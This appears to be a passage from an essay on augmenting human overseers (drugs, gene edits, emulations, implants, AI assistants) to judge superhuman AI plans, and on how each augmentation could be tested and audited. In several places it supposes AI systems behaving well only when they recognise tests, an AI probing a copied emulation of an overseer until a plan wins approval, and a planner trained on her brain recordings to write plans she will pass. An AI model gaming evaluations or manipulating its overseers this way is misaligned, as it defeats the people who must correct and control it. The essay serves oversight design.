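Even if enhancement leaves people's values unchanged, those values may not be good enough for their new abilities, as the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008. It is generally easier to do great harm than great good, and as knowledge grows, smaller groups become able to do great harm. Making people cleverer speeds this up, so Persson and Savulescu argued that humanity also urgently needs ways to improve people's moral character. They thought this was possible in principle because altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis.

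The risk of a catastrophe depends partly on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose that one in 100,000 people with that ability would want to use it. If 10,000 people have the ability, probably none of them would. If enhancement gives it to a million people, about ten would. Even if the other 999,990 were decent, that would make little difference unless they could stop the ten.

TsviBT illustrates a similar worry with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be a disaster but might not be too bad if the child also gained an adult's self-control. Ideally, he would also amplify wisdom and good judgement, but he expects that in practice people will amplify IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. A reader of his essay wished for a "WQ test" that would measure wisdom as IQ tests measure intelligence. Forecasting tests measure part of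 what this reader had in mind, but an accurate forecaster can still be reckless or cruel.

Persson and Savulescu's argument applies much more to enhancing the public than to enhancing a few overseers, whom a company could choose for their character. It is also not obvious what moral enhancement should change in an overseer. More concern for the people a plan might harm would make her more careful. But a treatment that made her friendlier could also make her more trusting, as people with Williams syndrome are, and that would make her a worse judge of a plan written to win her over.

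### Power over everyone else

Enhancing only a few people could also give them power over the rest of us, even if they didn't plot to get it. TsviBT lists ways this could happen, although he doesn't believe all the arguments he collects. The first enhanced people might form a close community, where they would hear the same ideas, make the same mistakes and correct one another less. Because they would be the cleverest people around, they might become too sure of themselves, and everyone else might defer to them too readily. They could then persuade society to let them build a dangerous AI system that they sincerely believed they could handle.

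He adds that society might be worse at noticing when an enhanced person was lying, overconfident or wrong. This is the evaluation gap again, now between the enhanced overseer and everyone who relies on her. If she approves the successor plan for reasons that nobody else at the company can follow, her colleagues can't check her judgement, just as she couldn't check the AI system's before her enhancement. Trusting her may still be better than trusting the AI system if they have known her for twenty years, and she has less opportunity to act on a large scale.

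Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards against a power grab are visible altruism, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution. They also recognise that in any group working together, some people's incentives will conflict with the group's purpose, and that this matters far more when that purpose is to create a superintelligence.

Candidates can fake altruism if they know selectors are looking for it. An ambitious candidate could behave generously until she had been enhanced, much as an AI model that recognises tests can behave well only during them. Selectors would do better to rely on what candidates did before the programme existed, especially any sacrifices they made without an audience. Human candidates have decades of such behaviour for selectors to examine, which is an advantage over a new AI system.

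Enhancing people slowly gives others time to notice a change in their values and stop. This could work with drugs or gene editing in adults, if those ever worked well enough, but it doesn't suit the embryo methods that TsviBT thinks most likely to work, because a child born with a 50-point advantage has it from the start. A programme could select embryos more strongly with each generation, but waiting for each generation to grow up would add decades. Embryos also have no record of altruism, so the programme can't use one to decide whom to enhance. It could instead choose altruistic overseers from among the enhanced adults, but by then the less altruistic ones would be just as clever.

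The institution's ordinary members would then have to write rules for people better than they are at finding loopholes. They could make this easier by giving enhanced overseers very little power beyond a veto. An overseer who can only reject plans can't seize much power that way, though she could hold up work for her own ends. If ordinary people also had to approve each plan, she couldn't push one through alone, but she might be persuasive enough that they always agreed. Yudkowsky and Soares want their enhanced researchers to design a superintelligence as well as judge one, which would require giving them far more power than a veto.

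## How an augmentation could itself be checked

A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness has good eyesight and was there at the time. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses this example to ask how people can judge an expert in a subject they don't know. An augmented overseer's colleagues are in much the same position. They may be unable to follow her reasons for approving a superhuman plan, but they can test her ability and examine the augmentation itself.

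People checking an augmentation would want to know who made it, whether it can change after the overseer adopts it, and whether anyone can measure its effects without relying on it. They would also want to know whether she can give it up, and how likely its faults are to coincide with the flaws in the plan she is judging.

| | Who makes it | Can it change later? | Can others measure its effects? | Can she give it up? | Could it share the plan's flaws? |
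|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | A drug company | No, though her response to it may | Yes, in trials against a placebo | Yes, usually within days | Very unlikely |
| Genetic change | A clinic or laboratory | No | Slowly, and never with the change switched off | No | Very unlikely |
| Brain emulation | A research group | Yes, anyone who controls the file can edit it | Yes, by running altered and unaltered copies | Staff can restore an earlier copy | Possibly, if AI filled gaps in the scan |
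| Implant | A device company | Yes, through software updates | Yes, by switching it on and off | She can switch it off, but removing it takes surgery | Only if it carries an AI system's output |
| AI assistant | An AI company, perhaps the planner's own | Yes, sometimes overnight | Yes, on problems with known answers | Yes, but her own skills may have faded | Quite likely, especially within one model family |

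The last column holds only if the AI system that produced the plan had no part in designing the drug, gene edit or implant. Otherwise, the augmentation would not be independent of that system.

### Why a drug is the easiest to check

Every modafinil tablet contains the same molecule, so a trial from ten years ago still applies to the tablet an overseer takes today. Researchers don't need to know how the drug works to test it. They give some people the drug and others a placebo, without telling anyone who got which, and compare the results.

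If a drug produced strong intelligence amplification, the benefit would be easy to confirm. A trial needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.21 SD, the average for methylphenidate, but only about six in each group to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 2 SD, or 30 IQ points. Finding rare side effects would take far more people.

A drug's effect also can't depend on which plan the overseer is reading. Thompson's back door worked because the compiler could detect the login program and leave other programs alone. A drug maker who wanted her to approve the successor plan could only make her more careless or more trusting in general, and a trial could detect that. Unfortunately, drugs that are this easy to check add very little to her abilities.

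Genes are just as fixed, and an enhanced adult would have had hers long before anyone built the AI whose plan she is judging. But nobody can switch off the enhancement to see how she would judge without it. Researchers would have to compare enhanced people with their siblings and wait about twenty years for the results. If the results were bad, the researchers couldn't undo the change.

An emulated overseer could provide a better control group than any drug trial. Researchers could start two copies from the same moment, alter one, and give both the same plan to judge. They could also question the emulation and the person they had scanned, if she was still alive, and look for differences in what the two cared about. But whoever held the file could change the emulated overseer without her knowledge. An AI system that obtained a copy could test drafts of a plan on it until it found one the overseer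 would approve.

### Implants with software that changes

Older brain implants did one job in a fixed way. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer ones accept software updates and must run for 12 to 15 years without physical access. A trial of the original software becomes less relevant with each update.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can describe in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effect they should have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each change. This seems sensible for a device that gradually gets better at moving a cursor. But an update to an implant that helped someone judge plans could change which mistakes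 she made without changing her average accuracy.

Some devices change even between updates. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain implants, contrasts a conventional stimulator, whose settings stay fixed, with an adaptive one that keeps learning when and how strongly to stimulate. The adaptive device might treat a patient better, but it could also drift unnoticed from the behaviour that researchers tested. The essay proposes limits on voltage, frequency and pulse width, with a clinical review whenever the device exceeds them. It also proposes that manufacturers keep every past version of the software so that doctors can return to a tested one.

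Both measures would be useful to an overseer, but electrical limits protect her brain better than her judgement. Adaptive stimulation for depression already acts on circuits involved in mood. A device could stay well within its limits and still make her slightly more cheerful, which might lead her to approve plans she would otherwise have questioned.

A speech decoder can introduce errors even when nobody has changed it, because its language model fills in likely words. Suppose the overseer tries to say that the small models "could not recognise tests". Her brain signals favour "not" over "now" by three to one, but the language model gives "now" five times the probability of "not" in that sentence. Multiplying the two gives odds of five to three in favour of "now", so the decoder outputs "now" and reverses her objection. Unusual objections are the most vulnerable, because the language model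 assigns their wording a low probability.

According to the essay, a decoder may be very confident in a wrong output when its user is tired, has changed medication or has ageing electrodes. The overseer should therefore read back the decoded words before anyone acts on them, and give her verdict another way, such as choosing between two large buttons. The manufacturer could also store what the decoder read from her brain separately from the language model's version, so that someone could compare them later.

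### An assistant that reads the plan

An AI assistant can change as easily as an implant's software, and unlike a drug, it has access to the plan the overseer is reading. It could be reliable on everything except plans of that kind. For example, if the assistant and the planner belong to the same model family, neither may have learned to consider whether models can tell when they are being tested. The planner would then leave the subject out of its proposal, and the assistant would not flag the omission.

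The company could freeze the assistant at one version, test that version thoroughly and refuse all updates. If testing takes three months and a new version appears every two months, this is the only way to give the overseer a fully tested version. But the planner would keep improving while the assistant stayed the same, so the company would eventually have to choose between an assistant it had tested and one that could keep up.

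An overseer who built her own assistant would depend less on an AI company, but hardly anyone can build one. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher makes the same point about ordinary citizens who might use AI assistants to understand the algorithms that govern them. They would have to rely on the experts who built the assistants, so they would be no less dependent on experts than before.

### Device security and mental privacy

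Someone who could change an overseer's implant could influence her verdicts, so everyone who depends on her needs the implant to be secure. Schroder and colleagues recommend that devices check that an update is genuine before installing it, and recover automatically if the installation fails. They also recommend separate logins for viewing data and changing settings, and that patients control when their implants connect to a network. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, also find gaps in the protection of neural devices, including some that manufacturers could begin to close immediately with existing computer security methods.

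These protections mainly guard against outsiders. A security check can confirm that an update came from the manufacturer, but not that it leaves the overseer's judgement intact. Someone would have to test her again to establish that. It would also be unwise to let the company that wants its plan approved hold the login for changing her settings.

A recording of an overseer's brain might reveal when her attention lapses or which arguments reassure her. If an AI company trained its planner on such recordings, the planner could learn to write plans she would approve. Keeping her neural data from the planner's developers would therefore protect her judgement as well as her privacy.

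The law on neural data is new and uneven. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut treat it as a distinct category of personal information, according to *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), a review by the law firm Cooley. Vermont has since recognised a right to protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) notes that the Vermont law has no means of enforcement, and that states disagree about what counts as neural data. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and its health privacy rules generally don't cover neural data, according to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. A bill to have a federal agency study the subject has stalled in Congress.

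UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for common cybersecurity standards, and for workers to be free to refuse neurotechnology or stop using it at any time. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) notes that the Recommendation creates no binding treaty obligations. If a country made it law, an AI company there couldn't require its overseers to have implants, and would need a way to continue reviewing a plan if an overseer switched off her implant halfway through.

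### Testing an augmented overseer

The most direct test is to give overseers problems whose answers are already known. Suppose the company has kept 100 old training proposals and has since learned that 40 of them had serious flaws. It could randomly assign overseers to work with or without the augmentation, and have both groups judge all 100. None of the proposals should have been in the AI assistant's training data, or it might have memorized which ones were flawed.

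The company should look separately at the flaws that the planner can't find. Suppose the planner reviews the same proposals and misses 10 of the 40 flaws. Unaided overseers catch 20 of the 40, including 4 of those 10. Augmented overseers catch 30, but only 2 of those 10. The augmentation raised the overall catch rate from 50% to 75% but halved it for the kind of flaw most likely to appear in the planner's own proposals.

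*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* uses a measure called excess joint error to track this kind of change. In its simplest form, it is the share of problems that a person and an AI model both get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were unrelated. In the study's figures, it was about 9 percentage points for unaided people and Sonnet, and about 14 for people who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers. A company would want an augmentation to lower this number.

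Even a good result would leave considerable doubt, because the test would include only 40 flawed proposals. An augmentation with a 5% chance of a shared failure on each one would still have no shared failures about 13% of the time. The company would need about 60 flawed proposals with no shared failures to be fairly sure the rate was below 5%, and about 300 to be fairly sure it was below 1%.

Planted faults could provide more cases. The company could prepare two versions of the successor proposal. One would include only test results from the small models. The other would also include researchers' observations of those models in situations that the models had no way of recognising as tests. An overseer who understands the problem should have more confidence in the second version. If she approves both with equal confidence, her augmentation hasn't helped her see why those observations matter.

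The company could also plant a fault in the augmentation itself. If the overseer had agreed to such trials, the company could sometimes replace her assistant with a copy that never mentions test recognition, and see whether she noticed the gap. It could similarly replace a drug with a placebo, or secretly turn off an implant for a session. If she felt just as confident in those sessions but caught fewer flaws, her confidence would be a poor guide to whether the augmentation was working. The company would have to keep these trials away from real decisions.

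An assistant from another developer could review a random sample of her verdicts, including those on plans that seemed straightforward. This second assistant would be useful even if it were no better than her usual one, because AI models from different developers make somewhat different mistakes. The company should compare the topics the two assistants raise as well as their conclusions. If one discusses test recognition at length and the other never mentions it, somebody should find out why, even if both recommend approval.

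### Taking the augmentation away

If overseers regularly spent periods working without the augmentation, the company could compare three scores. Suppose an overseer caught 50% of flaws before she ever used an assistant. After a year she catches 65% with it and 40% without it. She is 15 points better than she was originally when she uses the assistant, and 10 points worse when she works alone. A company that compared only the last two scores would overstate the assistant's benefit as 25 points.

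She could also use these periods to recheck her own verdicts. If she had written down her reasons for approving the successor plan, she could go through them again without help. She might well be able to follow the argument even if she couldn't find it by herself. If she couldn't follow it, she may have understood something that is now beyond her, or she may have been wrong, and her colleagues would have to find another way to decide which.

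The same periods could help detect value drift. Before she adopts the augmentation, she could record what risks she would accept for what benefits, using made-up cases that require no technical knowledge. For instance, she might accept a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system in return for a cure for a serious disease. If she later accepts 2%, both with and without the augmentation, it may have changed her in a way that removing it doesn't undo. People also change their minds for ordinary reasons, so the company would need to ask unaided overseers the same questions over the same period.

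These tests work for drugs, AI assistants, and any implants that the overseer can safely switch off. They aren't possible for someone with enhanced genes, because she has no unaided state to return to.

### Defending a verdict before unaided colleagues

One check would be to require an augmented overseer to explain each verdict to colleagues who have no augmentation. This would work best when she rejects a plan. If she rejected the successor plan, she could tell them that the small models could not recognise tests but the successor probably can. They might never have thought of this themselves, but they could understand it in a minute and design an experiment to check it instead of relying on her word.

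An augmented overseer's approval of a plan is harder to defend than her rejection, because approving it means claiming that it has no serious flaws. Her colleagues could check the points she raised, but they couldn't tell whether she had missed a flaw. A company could therefore reject a plan on her word alone, but require more evidence before going ahead with one she approved.

Her colleagues also have to be able to resist a bad argument from someone cleverer than they are. The company could test this by having her defend the wrong verdict on some of the old proposals. Suppose her colleagues believe her 90% of the time when she defends a right verdict and 60% of the time when she defends a wrong one. If half of her verdicts are right, hearing her defend one and believing her raises the chance that it is right only from 50% to 60%. If they believed her only 10% of the time when she defended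 a wrong verdict, the chance would rise to 90%.

### Where the tests stop working

Known answers exist only for problems that people have solved, and superhuman plans are harder than those. Researchers could simulate this gap by giving the augmentation to beginners and having experts mark their answers. If beginners with help judged as well as experts without it, experts with help might be able to judge plans that no unaided person can. But the company would be assuming that what works on easy problems also works on much harder ones. The successor proposal makes the same kind of assumption when it uses results from small models to predict how a large one will behave.

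Another approach is to increase augmentation in small steps. Goldman, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, describes how scientists decide whom to believe. A scientist judges some colleagues directly, by comparing their opinions with her own, and others indirectly, through colleagues she already trusts. In the same way, unaided people could test slightly augmented overseers, who could then test more heavily augmented ones, so that each group would judge people only a little more capable than itself. But if each of five steps had a 95% chance of being sound, all five would be sound only about 77% of the time. A mistake shared by every group could also go undetected.

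Some superhuman plans produce results that people can check later. An overseer could start with easily reversed plans, predict the result of each and build up a record. Being right about 50 plans whose results arrive within a month would be real evidence of her ability. It would be weaker evidence that she can judge a plan whose flaw would appear only after the successor was in use, because her record covers only plans with quick results.

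An AI assistant, like the successor, might do well only when it recognises a test. Tests that use old proposals, planted faults or sessions with a second assistant could all look different from real work. The company could disguise these tests by mixing them in with ordinary proposals, but a superhuman plan would still be recognisable as real work, because no person could have written one as a test.

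An enhanced person can recognise a test, although the drug or gene that enhanced her can't. If she has motives of her own to hide, tests may not reveal them. She could give careful verdicts for years while waiting for the plan she wanted to let through.

### What the public could accept

Most people would have to live with the results of an augmented overseer's judgments without ever meeting her or seeing the plans she judged. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policymakers who lack technical knowledge ask whether they can make sense of an expert's arguments, which experts seem more credible, and which side more experts support. It also suggests that they look for interests and biases and check each expert's track record.

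Some of this advice would work poorly for augmented overseers. The public might be unable to follow their arguments. If twenty of them used the same assistant and all approved a plan, the public would have little more evidence than if only one had approved it. Interests are easier to check, since anyone can ask who employs an overseer and whether she owns shares in the company whose plan she is judging. A published track record would probably help most, but readers would need some expertise to tell whether it came from hard cases or easy ones.

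Danaher doubts that good verdicts would be enough to make a public decision legitimate, because he thinks legitimacy also depends on whether the people affected can understand the decision and take part in it. He worries about "algocracy", in which algorithms that nobody can follow make or shape important decisions. Having experts review the algorithms would give more power to the few people who can understand them, and an augmented overseer would be an extreme example of such an expert.

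He considers whether everyone could have the enhancement. This might narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts, but he thinks that people enhanced to about the limit of present human ability still couldn't understand the most complicated algorithms. The most workable answer he finds is for the law to allow only systems that people can review, and for enhancement to be widely available so that reviewing them doesn't become the privilege of a few. For superhuman plans, this would mean approving only those that people could understand with a widely available augmentation. He is pessimistic about getting both measures in place in time.

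Danaher also denies that an overseer has understood a plan just because her AI assistant has. He accepts that tools might be part of a person's mind, but thinks legitimate decisions require conscious understanding of the reasons for them. Someone who does a sum with a calculator doesn't consciously follow the steps. On this view, an overseer who couldn't explain her assistant's reasoning might give the right verdict and still lack the authority to decide for everyone else.

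Other philosophers think he gives opacity too much weight. According to *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, decisions that people can't understand are illegitimate only when the lack of understanding leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to it. People already accept many decisions they can't follow, such as an engineer's judgement that a bridge is safe. They have some protection if the engineer is wrong, because they can find out who approved the bridge and go to court. The public could ask for similar protection when overseers are augmented, including the right to know what augmentation each of them used.

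Lawyers have proposed a related duty for companies that make neural devices. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in the interests of someone who can't reasonably monitor what is done on their behalf. That description fits the maker of an overseer's implant, and it also fits the overseer, who acts for a public that can't monitor her work. Critics reply that a technology company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. An overseer employed by an AI company would face the same conflict, so the public would have good reason to want someone else to pay her.

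The public would also need people with the power to remove her or her augmentation. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. One person might check individual decisions while others look for patterns over days or weeks, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. They also recommend that organisations document how their oversight tools can fail, and judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control. An augmented overseer could create the same illusion if everyone above her approved whatever she approved.

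The public could reasonably let such a person block the successor plan even if nobody else understood why, because the company could usually try again with another design. But her approval would commit everyone to a risk they might be unable to reverse. Before relying on it, the public could reasonably ask for her test results on flaws that the planner had missed, a review by people with a different augmentation, and a way to stop the successor if she turned out to be wrong.
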